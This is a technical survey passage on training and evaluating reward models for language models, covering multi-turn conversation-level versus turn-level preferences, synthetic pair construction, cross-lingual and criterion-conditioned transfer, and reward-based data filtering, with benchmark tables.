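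A reply is hardest to score when its consequences appear late in the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for six without mentioning that one guest cannot eat gluten. One assistant writes a lasagne recipe, and another first asks about allergies. A labeller who sees only these two replies may well prefer the recipe. A few messages later, after buying wheat pasta, the user mentions the guest, and asking turns out to have been better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives clarifying questions as an example of this problem, along with a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake until the rest of the negotiation shows the plan behind it. The paper therefore argues for labels that compare whole conversations.

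### The next reply or the whole conversation

Developers can train a reward model on either of two kinds of conversation pair. In a turn-level pair, the two conversations are identical up to the last reply. In a conversation-level pair, they share only the user's first message, so the user's later messages can differ as well as the replies. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences of both kinds and defined a loss for each.

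Write z for the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and a_c and a_r for the chosen and rejected replies. With r for the reward and σ for the logistic function, the turn-level loss is

−log σ(r(z, a_c) − r(z, a_r)).

For the conversation-level loss, write x for the user's first message, and v_c and v_r for everything that follows it in the chosen and rejected conversations:

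−log σ(r(x, v_c) − r(x, v_r)).

Turn-level and conversation-level labels both use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and a linear head works unchanged with either because it reads the hidden state at the end of the text. They differ in how much text one label covers. A turn-level label covers a single reply, while a conversation-level label for a five-turn conversation covers five replies and is also affected by what the user said in between. A conversation-level label can reflect the value of the question about allergies, but it doesn't show that the question was the reason for the choice.

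### InterMT's results on the number of turns

InterMT's conversations mix text and images. A user might ask for a drawing of a vase and then ask for a different style. Language models and image tools expanded 15,604 opening questions into about 52,600 conversations by branching into several possible follow-up questions and answers at each step. About 42% of the conversations have five or more turns. Annotators rated the individual turns and then the whole conversation.

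The team trained reward models on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of decoder-only models that can also process images, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test conversations started from questions that were not in the training data. Models trained on turn-level preferences matched people's judgements better than models trained on conversation-level preferences. One plausible reason is that a turn-level label makes it clearer which part of the conversation led to the preference.

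However, models trained on whole conversations transferred more easily to single turns than models trained on single turns did to whole conversations. Chen and colleagues suggest that preferences about a whole conversation reflect the user's lasting aims, while preferences about one turn depend more on the moment.

To test the effect of conversation length, the team trained on the first k turns and tested on later ones, using the same amount of data and computation for each value of k. Accuracy on the later turns rose with k, so training on a few turns helps the model score turns it has never trained on. The benefit shrank as the tested turns moved further beyond the training turns. The team offers three possible explanations: diminishing returns, early turns becoming less relevant, and users changing their minds. The experiment does not distinguish between them, and it is unclear how well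 the result applies to conversations without images.

InterMT also tested large models as judges using prompting alone, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. When the models rated conversations on a scale, their ratings correlated with people's at only 0.18 to 0.24 for single turns and 0.09 to 0.19 for whole conversations. InterMT concludes that these models judge single turns better. But when the models compared two options, they were right 50 to 55% of the time for both turns and conversations, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on whole conversations (54.9%) than on turns (53.1%). Asking GPT-4.1 for its reasons raised its correlation on whole conversations from 0.12 to 0.19 but lowered its accuracy in comparing them from 54.9% to 51.4%.

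Turn-level labels can be unreliable. In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of support for people in crisis, clinicians labeled conversations turn by turn. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels for the final turn of the same conversations reached 0.64. *DistressBench* withdrew its analysis of individual turns as a result.

### Pairs that differ only in the last turn

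Comparing two long conversations takes an annotator much longer than comparing two replies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets therefore consist mostly of single-turn pairs, plus longer conversations in which only the final reply differs. Anthropic's dialogues and the older Skywork dataset are both of this kind. A reward model trained on them gets little signal about the quality of the conversation before the final reply.

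The Bradley-Terry loss ignores any constant added to both scores in a pair. In a turn-level pair, both replies follow the same conversation history, so the model can raise or lower both scores by any amount based on that history without changing the loss.

Suppose the dinner conversation has two versions, one in which the assistant's earlier replies all respect the gluten restriction and one in which they ignore it. Each version ends in a pair of replies, one better than the other. One reward model scores the better and worse replies 2 and 1 after the careful history, and 0 and −1 after the careless one. A second model scores them 0 and −1 after the careful history, and 2 and 1 after the careless one. Both models have the same loss of 0.31 per pair because the difference within every pair is 1, but the second model gives its highest score to a conversation in which the assistant kept suggesting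 wheat pasta.

A conversation-level pair distinguishes the two models. In this pair, the careful conversation with the better ending is chosen and the careless one with the worse ending is rejected. The first model scores the chosen conversation 2 and the rejected one −1, so its loss is 0.05. The second model scores them 0 and 1, so its loss is 1.31.

Real reward models are unlikely to behave as badly as the second model. A network that has learned from single-turn pairs to penalise ignored requests will probably also penalise some that occur earlier in the conversation, though no pair in the training data requires it to. The data also allows each turn's score to contain a different arbitrary constant, so adding up the scores of individual turns is not a safe way to score a conversation.

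The last-turn problem can occur even when the model receives the full conversation, because the model may have no incentive to use the earlier messages. It is separate from truncation, which removes early messages from the input of a model with a short context window.

### How MUSIC builds its pairs

MUSIC, short for Multi-Step Instruction Contrast, is a way to generate conversation pairs that differ over several turns, without human labels. It uses one language model to play the user and another to play the assistant. The procedure is as follows:

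1. Take a conversation from an existing preference dataset, pick one of its turns at random, and keep everything up to that turn. Make two copies.
2. In each copy, have the simulated user write the next message.
3. In the chosen copy, have the simulated assistant answer that message normally.
4. In the rejected copy, have the assistant invent a closely related but different request, and then write a good answer to the invented request.
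5. Add the user's message and the answer to each copy, throw away the invented request, and return to step 2, for up to five new turns.

For example, suppose the simulated user asks how to prepare the lasagne the night before. In the rejected copy, the assistant might invent a request for how to prepare it on the day and answer that instead. The finished text contains the user's question, followed by fluent advice that doesn't fit it. The next turn adds another answer that slightly misses the user's request. The chosen copy is better by construction, and the difference runs through all the new turns. MUSIC in effect extends the method behind RewardBench's adversarial LLMBar pairs to a whole conversation.

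The method covers only some of the ways a conversation can go wrong, because each bad answer misses the user's latest message. The instruction doesn't ask the assistant to contradict an earlier reply or forget an earlier condition, and no step sets up a choice that causes trouble later. The pairs teach a reward model that every turn matters, but they may teach it less about how turns depend on one another.

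The rejected copies could also contain an easy cue, because the simulated user can see the bad answers and may object or repeat the question. A reward model could learn to lower its score whenever the user sounds dissatisfied, without judging the answers. Real users complain too, so this cue has some value, but it wouldn't help choose a reply before the user has reacted to it.

### Testing MUSIC

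Li and colleagues started from the roughly 80,000 pairs that Skywork AI used for its older reward models. After removing conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, they had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 synthetic pairs from MUSIC. Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated both the user and the assistant in the synthetic pairs. They trained two reward models on Gemma 2 9B Instruct with a linear head, one on the original pairs alone and one on both sets.

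The main test was best-of-N selection over three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro again played the user, and Gemma 2 9B Instruct was the assistant. At each turn, Gemma generated 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the conversation continued from the highest-scoring one. The 1,000 opening prompts came from Anthropic's dialogues and UltraInteract. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations in both orders.

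The conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model won more often on both sets of prompts, and the gap generally widened as the number of candidates grew. Selecting responses with either reward model easily beat generating them without selection. Training on the original pairs alone was therefore already useful in conversation, and adding the synthetic pairs helped further.

The team also ran the original RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn prompts, to check that the new pairs did not reduce performance. The table gives accuracy in percent.

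| Training pairs | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Original and MUSIC | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 | 87.2 |

The largest gain is in reasoning, which MUSIC does not target. Li and colleagues suspect that coherent multi-turn conversations help a model assess reasoning steps. A simpler explanation is that the MUSIC-trained model saw more varied data and repeated less of it. Both models trained for 2,500 steps with a batch size of 64, or 160,000 pairs, which is about 2.2 passes over the original pairs but only 1.5 over the larger set. A third model, trained on 31,000 extra single-turn pairs, would have shown how much of the improvement comes from spreading the differences over several turns.

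Gemma 2 is a decoder-only model whose last token can attend to every earlier turn, yet better training pairs could still improve the baseline. Replacing a small encoder with a large decoder therefore doesn't solve the last-turn problem by itself. The training pairs also have to reward the model for using the history.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the synthetic pairs, simulated the user in the test and picked the winners, with no human judges, so part of the advantage may come from matching Gemini's preferences. The gain on RewardBench is some reassurance, since its labels do not come from Gemini, but it is only weak evidence about conversations. The 2,048-token limit also restricted the test to three turns, one fewer than in the dinner conversation.

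### Same backbone, new training conversations

Two other studies support the idea that training data is a large part of the problem. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) froze the backbone of ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and trained only a small scoring network on top, using about 11,000 pairs of whole conversations in Chinese. Five large language models had labelled each pair, and the training also estimated each model's reliability. The table shows percentage agreement with human choices, excluding ties.

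| Evaluator | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | Everyday conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM | 80.5 | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| New scoring network, same backbone | 91.9 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 79.5 | 78.2 |

The backbone did not change, so its hidden states must already have contained much of the information needed to judge conversations. The new network and its training pairs made the score depend on that information. Tang and colleagues changed the scoring network and the data together, and they report no results by number of turns. (The paper calls this architecture "encoder-based" because the backbone turns text into a vector, but Llama 3 is a decoder.)

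*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models in a setting closer to real deployment. It uses 318 simulated customer-service conversations, averaging 16.6 turns, and in each one the agent breaks some of the company's rules. The reward model has to classify every turn by whether the agent complied. The table shows results in percent for five of the nine reward models on the airline conversations. The last column gives the share of conversations in which the model classified every turn correctly.

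| Reward model | Type | Compliant turns | Violations | Whole conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| URM, Llama 8B | Classifier head | 94.9 | 46.4 | 37.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Classifier head | 89.4 | 33.7 | 9.8 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | Classifier head | 24.7 | 89.5 | 2.4 |
| CompassJudger 7B | Generative | 88.7 | 43.7 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 16B | Generative | 53.6 | 83.4 | 6.1 |

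No reward model got more than 38% of conversations entirely right in any of the three industries. These figures are low partly because one wrong turn makes the whole conversation count as wrong. A model that was right on 90% of turns, with independent errors, would get only 21% of 15-turn conversations entirely right.

The comparison is also unfair to the classifier heads. The team treated a positive score as compliant and a negative one as a violation, but a score of zero has no meaning under the Bradley-Terry loss. On the airline conversations, InternLM2 wrongly flags about three-quarters of the compliant turns, while URM misses more than half of the violations. These opposite errors may reflect where each model's scores are centred more than how well it separates good turns from bad. Fitting a threshold on a few labelled conversations would have been a better test. The generative models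 were at a different disadvantage because they received only the rulebook and a single turn, while the classifier heads received the conversation up to that turn. We therefore can't tell from the table which readout is better for long conversations.

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to training on single-turn preferences. Their best evidence is a Qwen3 8B model that they fine-tuned on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. Its task was harder because it also had to name the rule that applied to each turn. The share of airline conversations it got fully correct rose from 1.2% to 51.5%. In healthcare and insurance, which it was not trained on, the share rose from under 2% to 45.7% and 39.4%, respectively. Since the architecture stayed the same, a modest amount of suitable training evidently mattered more.

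### Comparisons between designs

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) comes closest to comparing linear heads with generative judges by length of history. Its benchmark simulates courses of psychological counselling, each six sessions long. The chosen reply is the counsellor's original, and language models wrote the rejected replies with subtle flaws, such as judging the client or not listening. Besides ordinary pairs, the benchmark has a harder test in which the counsellor's reply must beat four flawed ones.

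The paper reports that linear heads outperform generative judges in every session. This cannot be true of every model, because the generative judge DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 75.7% overall, higher than two of the three linear heads (72.3% and 70.7%). As groups, the three linear heads average 73.2% and the three generative judges 72.0%, a small difference between models that also differ in size and training. The best linear head improved from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones, so a longer history did not hurt it. But the models received earlier sessions as summaries, which kept the input short, and the later sessions cover different topics. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these models read a long conversation in full.

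Rankings on general benchmarks do not always carry over to PRMB. The Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which beat all the smaller versions on the seven benchmarks described earlier, scores 59.3% on PRMB, below the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 version at 62.1%. Writing an analysis first did not help the generative judges much, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.7% to 82.8% on pairs and from 62.7% to 57.8% on the harder test.

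Zhou and colleagues tested no encoders. The nearest comparison that includes one is an entry to a 2025 competition on rating whole conversations for qualities such as empathy and relevance. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT (395 million parameters) with a linear regression head and compared it with prompted decoders of 7 to 8 billion parameters. ModernBERT's long context window avoids most truncation. Its scores correlated well with people's for some qualities on the validation conversations, but less well on the final test set, where the prompted decoders did better.

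The training set was too small for this result to be strong evidence against encoders. The competition supplied 185 labelled conversations, half of which went to validation, and the team added 244 from older datasets whose rating categories matched only roughly. The test conversations were longer, averaging 21 turns instead of 15, and people had rated them on different scales. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting. A prompted decoder needs no training on the ratings, so it cannot overfit to them in the same way. The experiment therefore compares training on very little data with no training as much as it compares two architectures.

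Nobody seems to have published a controlled test that trains an encoder, a decoder with a linear head and a generative judge on the same conversations and reports accuracy by number of turns. The common claim that encoders are poor at judging dialogue therefore rests partly on inference. Researchers have measured low scores for particular old encoders on hard chat questions, and a 512-token window certainly loses part of a long conversation. But people only infer that an encoder with a long window, good pretraining and suitable conversation pairs would still fall further behind a decoder with every added turn. The inference is reasonable because the decoders in use are larger and were trained on far more dialogue, but neither advantage comes from the attention pattern.

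A useful test would also have to keep difficulty constant as conversations get longer. In *DistressBench*, language models score 0.685 on multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on single-turn ones, but the paper does not attribute the gap to the extra turns, because the multi-turn tasks may be harder or marked more strictly. Planting the same mistake at different points in otherwise identical conversations would avoid this problem. *RankJudge* (2026) already generates multi-turn conversations with controlled types of error for testing judges, so much of what this test needs already exists. Researchers would still need to vary where the error occurs and run all three designs on the resulting conversations.

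## Transfer to tasks, languages and preferences not seen in training

Reward models usually score text that differs from their training pairs. The text may differ in the task, the language, the wording of the request or the criterion for a good answer, and each difference requires a different kind of generalization.

| What is new | What the model must carry over | What commonly goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
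| Task, such as code after general chat | A way of checking whether an answer is right | The model falls back on style or length |
| Language | Judgements that hold in any language | The backbone understands the new language less well |
| Wording of the same request | The meaning behind the words | The ranking changes with the phrasing |
| Criterion for a good answer | The ability to apply a stated preference | The model applies the preference it learned in training |

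### New tasks

A reward model that is good at one task can be useless on another. For example, the linear head that Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract's reasoning pairs did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning section. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use the gap between RewardBench and RM-Bench to argue in *PaTaRM* that such failures are typical of linear heads.

Their own model, PaTaRM, is a reasoning reward model that judges one answer at a time. It writes some general criteria and some specific to the prompt, then scores the answer. Preference pairs don't include correct scores, so the training compares several sampled judgements of each answer. If the rejected answer's scores average 5.5, a judgement that gives the chosen answer 7 is rewarded, and one that gives it 5 is not. The team also trained linear heads on the same pairs and backbones. The table gives accuracy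 in percent. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in RM-Bench's easy comparisons, but not in its hard ones.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 46.6 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompting only | 78.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, linear head | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 56.2 |
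| Qwen3 8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, prompting only | 81.9 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, linear head | 89.9 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 73.0 |

Both linear heads score about 8 points higher than the prompted backbone on RewardBench and slightly lower on RM-Bench. Jian and colleagues conclude that linear heads overfit to the benchmark's distribution at the expense of general reasoning. The last two columns suggest a more specific explanation, that the model learned from its training pairs to prefer elaborate answers. With the 8B backbone, training the linear head raised accuracy on the easy comparisons by 5.1 points and lowered it on the hard ones by 6.6. A general loss of reasoning ability should have lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons too.

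Jian and colleagues also conclude that linear heads need a lot of data, because their 8B linear head scores below the older Skywork models on RewardBench despite a stronger backbone. This evidence is weak because the older Skywork models learned from only about 80,000 pairs, and the paper marks both as possibly contaminated by benchmark material in their training data. Contamination would inflate their RewardBench scores and exaggerate their drop on RM-Bench. PaTaRM and its linear-head baselines trained mainly on a subset of Skywork's data, so they may be contaminated too.

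Skywork-Reward-V2 provides better evidence. It puts a linear head on the same Qwen3 8B backbone and scores 82.6 on RM-Bench, above PaTaRM's 78.7. It was trained on about 26 million pairs, so linear heads may well need more data than PaTaRM does. But in the Skywork team's experiments, more data helped only when it was curated. The poor transfer seems to come from which qualities are preferred in the training pairs, and a linear head can avoid it when the pairs are good.

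### Training on web text without labels

A reward model can also transfer from text that contains no preferences. In a pilot study for *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues trained linear heads on 11 million tokens of mathematical web pages. They cut the text into passages of 1,536 tokens and used the first 512 tokens of each as the prompt. The true continuation counted as the chosen answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the batch counted as rejected answers. A batch of 32 passages thus yielded 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The loss was the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty on the square of each score, which kept the scores near zero.

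The 11 million tokens amount to only about 7,200 passages. With Llama 3.2 3B as the backbone, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by up to 7.7 points over the same model with its untrained random head. The gain was 16.1 points in mathematics, 5.4 in safety and 7.4 on the remaining subsets. These gains are based on the best values reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. Four backbones reached the following scores.

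| Backbone | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 |

With random heads, Llama 3.2 3B averages about 26% on RewardBench 2, close to guessing. Training raises this to 36.2%, which is still low compared with the 84.1% reached by the Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The Qwen scores are higher partly because the instruction-tuned backbones already did better before this training. Those backbones had also learned from human feedback or something like it, so "no human labels" describes only the last stage.

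The model seems to learn whether a continuation belongs to its prompt. This would explain the transfer to safety and general questions, where a good answer also has to fit the request. The gain depends heavily on how difficult the rejected continuations are. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only at sentence boundaries, the overall gain shrank from 7.7 to 0.8 points. They attribute this to their packing procedure, which discarded many passages and left batches of unrelated ones. When passages can be cut anywhere, a batch often contains neighbouring passages from one document, and the model has to use finer details to tell which one comes next.

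The team also used the 7B model as the reward model in reinforcement learning. This raised a Llama 3.2 3B policy's score on the MATH test from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as with the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 (41.9%). However, the same backbone with an untrained head raised the score to 39.9%, so the training on web text accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained.

The method also saves little money where language models already supply the labels. Fan and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o to generate and label the roughly 850,000 pairs in RLHFlow's mixture would cost about $5,700, less than a cent per pair. The method is more attractive in fields where neither people nor language models give reliable labels.

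### New languages

Zero-shot transfer to a new language works if the backbone maps a good answer in Spanish to nearly the same hidden state as a good answer in English. Multilingual pretraining makes this plausible, and two studies from 2024 tested it directly.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them to improve policies in another. They tested summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. The summarisation backbone was mT5-XL, an encoder-decoder model. Human judges preferred the aligned policy to the unaligned one in up to about 70% of cases. Across all 30 pairs of different languages in summarisation, best-of-N selection with a foreign-language reward model won 58.8% of comparisons, as judged by the language model PaLM 2-L. When the reward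 model's training data was translated into the target language instead, the win rate was 57.5%.

A reward model trained in a different language sometimes beat one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to favor particular words, which a policy in the same language can exploit but a policy in another language rarely produces. To check this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. The predictions were better when the reward model scored text in its own language, which fits the explanation, but the difference was very small (an R² of 0.65 compared with 0.63).

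Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, ran the closest test for decoder-only models. They put linear heads on instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B and trained them on 86,000 English pairs or on a machine translation of the same pairs. They then tested them on RewardBench, translated into four languages. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

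| Test language | Llama, trained in that language | Llama, trained in English | Qwen, trained in that language | Qwen, trained in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

Training on English gives the higher score in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama's whole advantage comes from the reasoning section, where it leads by 26.7 points. It trails the Chinese-trained model by 14.0 points on ordinary chat and by an average of 2.8 points across the three sections other than reasoning. These results favor Chinese training data for a Chinese chat assistant and English training data for a Chinese coding assistant.

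Hong and colleagues attribute the result to the damage that training does to the backbone. They compared the final hidden states for the same text in five languages. Training on English kept these states closest to those of the original model, while training on Korean drew the states for different languages together the most. Another explanation is that machine translation garbled some of the training pairs, especially those with code or mathematics. All the non-English pairs were translations, so the experiment cannot show whether pairs written by native speakers would work better than English ones.

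Reward models lose a lot of accuracy outside English, with or without a linear head. On one translated benchmark, accuracy fell from 90.4% in English to 69.6% in Chinese for ArmoRM and from 89.4% to 73.1% for OffsetBias, both linear-head models. It fell from 86.7% to 72.1% for GPT-4o and from 90.0% to 74.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. Translation errors in the test questions may explain part of each drop. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained in English correctly ranked 57 to 68% of pairs of forum answers translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese, compared with 51 to 60% for the untrained backbone.

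Generative judges seem to have an advantage when a question depends on local culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) ranks the best linear-head model only fifth across languages, although linear heads were competitive or better in English. All types of reward model did worse in languages with less training text, such as Thai and Vietnamese. Writing an analysis does not reliably fix this, because many language models struggle to reason coherently in such languages, as *mR3* (2025) points out.

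The older Skywork model on Gemma 2 27B was the best linear head in the cultural ranking, and its successors may do better. In *CroCo* (2026), the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 outperformed earlier baselines on a benchmark in 23 languages other than English. The model's training pairs come from a mostly English pool, so a better backbone and better English pairs evidently help in other languages.

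### New wording and stated preferences

Razin and colleagues found that, in some tests, rewording the answers hurts implicit rewards more than linear heads. *RMGAP*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests how reward models handle reworded requests and users who want different things from the same request.

The dataset starts from questions in public benchmarks. For each question, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Given all four answers, another model then wrote a separate prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best. For example, a question about armed robbery became a request for a precise definition for legal documents and a request for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The dataset contains 1,097 sets, each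 with four answers and twelve prompts. Language models did most of the quality control, and people checked a fifth of the sets.

A reward model that ignored the stated preference would always rank the four answers the same way. Because each answer is the right one for some prompt, such a model would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best answer 25% of the time. The table compares this baseline with some of the 24 configurations tested. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking of the four answers.

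| Model | Readout | Pairs (%) | Best of four (%) | Consistency (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ranking (calculated) | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Linear head | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | Probability of "YES" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | Written ranking | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | Written score from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
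| Two DPO-trained models | Implicit reward | 54.5–55.4 | 29.9–31.1 | 55.9–58.8 |

A linear head on an 8-billion-parameter model thus matches a prompted model about 30 times its size. The implicit rewards are barely better than a fixed ranking. Their high consistency doesn't show that they are good, because scores that depend little on the prompt will change little when it is reworded. In the closest comparison of linear heads with implicit rewards, a linear-head model from the Tulu 3 family scores 62.7% on pairs and a DPO-trained model from the same family scores 55.4%.

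Unlike the linear heads, the generative judges are general-purpose instruction-tuned models with no specific training as reward models. Those that score answers with a whole number from 1 to 10 often give two answers the same score, and the benchmark counts ties as errors, which is how a prompted Qwen2.5 7B can score 43.8% on pairs. When the judges write rankings instead, the software shuffles the answers each time, so the low consistency partly reflects sensitivity to answer order. *RMGAP* attributes the low consistency to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible rankings at once.

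Leaked questions are less of a concern for this benchmark than for most. Its sources include MATH-500 and HumanEval, which many models have probably seen in training. But the new prompts ask for a particular style, and all the mathematics and code answers had to pass a correctness check, so remembering a solution would not reveal which answer is preferred.

### Criteria given in the prompt

In *RMGAP* the preference is implicit in a situation, but a developer can also state it outright, for example "prefer the shorter answer". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed making the reward depend on instructions in ordinary language as early as 2018.

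An ordinary linear head scores answer y to prompt x as w · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the hidden state after the prompt and answer. Once training ends, w and the backbone are fixed. If two cooks send the same request, but one wants a bare shopping list and the other wants every step explained, the model still gives each answer one score. It must therefore rank the two answers the same way for both cooks and be wrong for one of them. Changing that ranking requires new training.

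If the input also contains a criterion k, the score becomes w · h(k, x, y). The weights w are still fixed, but the hidden state h, and therefore the ranking, can now change with the criterion. This does not require a generative model. The head is a problem only if the criterion is missing from the input, or if the backbone could fit the training pairs without using it. In one practical example, *Relic* (2025) made rewards from linear heads more reliable for low-resource Indian languages by adding a few well-chosen examples to the input, without any fine-tuning.

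*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow criteria they have never seen. Its benchmark, RABench, combines 50 written principles with prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models wrote the answers, four produced the rankings, and two people checked the rankings. The team trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 150 other principles to reason about answers and rank them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

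| Model | RABench |
| --- | --- |
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B, linear head | 63.0 |
| FsfairX, Llama 8B, linear head | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompting only | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything, without principles | 67.4 |
| RewardAnything, without reasoning | 73.9 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompting only | 82.5 |

The version without principles still ranked two-thirds of the pairs correctly, though it had no information about the criterion. An answer that follows a principle well must therefore often be better by ordinary standards too. This means the linear heads' scores don't prove that they followed the principles, and a score of 82% overstates how well a model switches standards. RewardAnything also learned from rankings produced in much the same way as the benchmark's, so part of its lead may come from learning those judges' preferences. Some of these models may have already seen the RewardBench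 prompts, although the answers and rankings are new.

### How much comes from changing the standard

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used a language model to extract criteria, such as "clarity: yes" or "accuracy of information: no", from written human feedback on about 40,000 pairs of answers. They kept only criteria on which the annotators agreed, which left 33,000 examples with 1,414 different criteria. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response meets a given criterion. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so the model doesn't need to write an analysis first. For comparison, they trained a linear head on the same prompts and responses.

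| Model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head, no criterion | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| "Yes" token, trained and tested on one criterion | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| "Yes" token, trained on many, tested with one | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| "Yes" token, criterion chosen for each category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

On RM-Bench, changing the criterion at test time accounts for only 1.7 of the 5.1 points between the first and last rows, and for 0.9 of the 16.3 points on the hard comparisons. On those hard comparisons, switching from the linear head to a "Yes" token with a single criterion adds 8.0 points. Training on many separate criteria adds another 7.4, perhaps because it teaches the model to distinguish accuracy from presentation. The choice of criterion matters more on JudgeBench, where it adds 5.4 points. However, the team picked a criterion to suit each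 category of question, which also gave the model a hint about what to look for.

Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which three people unanimously agreed that one response meets a criterion and the other does not. The "Yes"-token model scores 91.6%, and the linear head, which never sees the criterion, scores 89.5%. This advantage is small, about ten pairs, because the criteria cover qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as relevance and no repetition, so a model with one fixed standard does almost as well. A version that reasons first scores 83.8%, although it leads on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason put too much weight on correctness.

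*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) ran a stricter test, giving models some criteria that should reverse their ordinary preferences and others that should make their choices random. The models had considerable room for improvement, although larger and instruction-tuned ones made better use of added context. The quality of the criterion also matters. Yu and colleagues got better results from principles with clear priorities and structured rules than from vague ones. But the filtered principles that Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek took from GPT-4o helped less on precise instruction-following than on hard chat. On precise instruction-following, Gemma 2 27B scored 57.3% with them and 55.8% with its own principles.

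## Filtering data, choosing among samples and labelling preferences

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. Developers use it to remove weak examples from a training set, to pick the best of several answers, and to label preference pairs that then train another model. The reward model stays fixed in all of these uses. The Bradley-Terry loss trains it only to compare answers to the same prompt, as selection and labelling do, but filtering compares answers to different prompts.

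### Filtering training data

A filter scores every candidate example and keeps either those above a threshold or a fixed top fraction. *TableGPT-R1* (2025), a paper on a language model for working with tables, used a reward system to score each example's reference answer from 0 to 1 and kept examples scoring at least 0.7. It then had the current model answer each remaining question five times, scored those answers with the same reward system, and labelled a question hard if the average was below 0.3.

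*FineInstructions* (2026) filters synthetic data at the scale of pretraining, where a small judge is almost necessary. Its judge has 3.8 billion parameters and rates each instruction-answer pair from 1 to 5. Only pairs rated at least 4 are kept.

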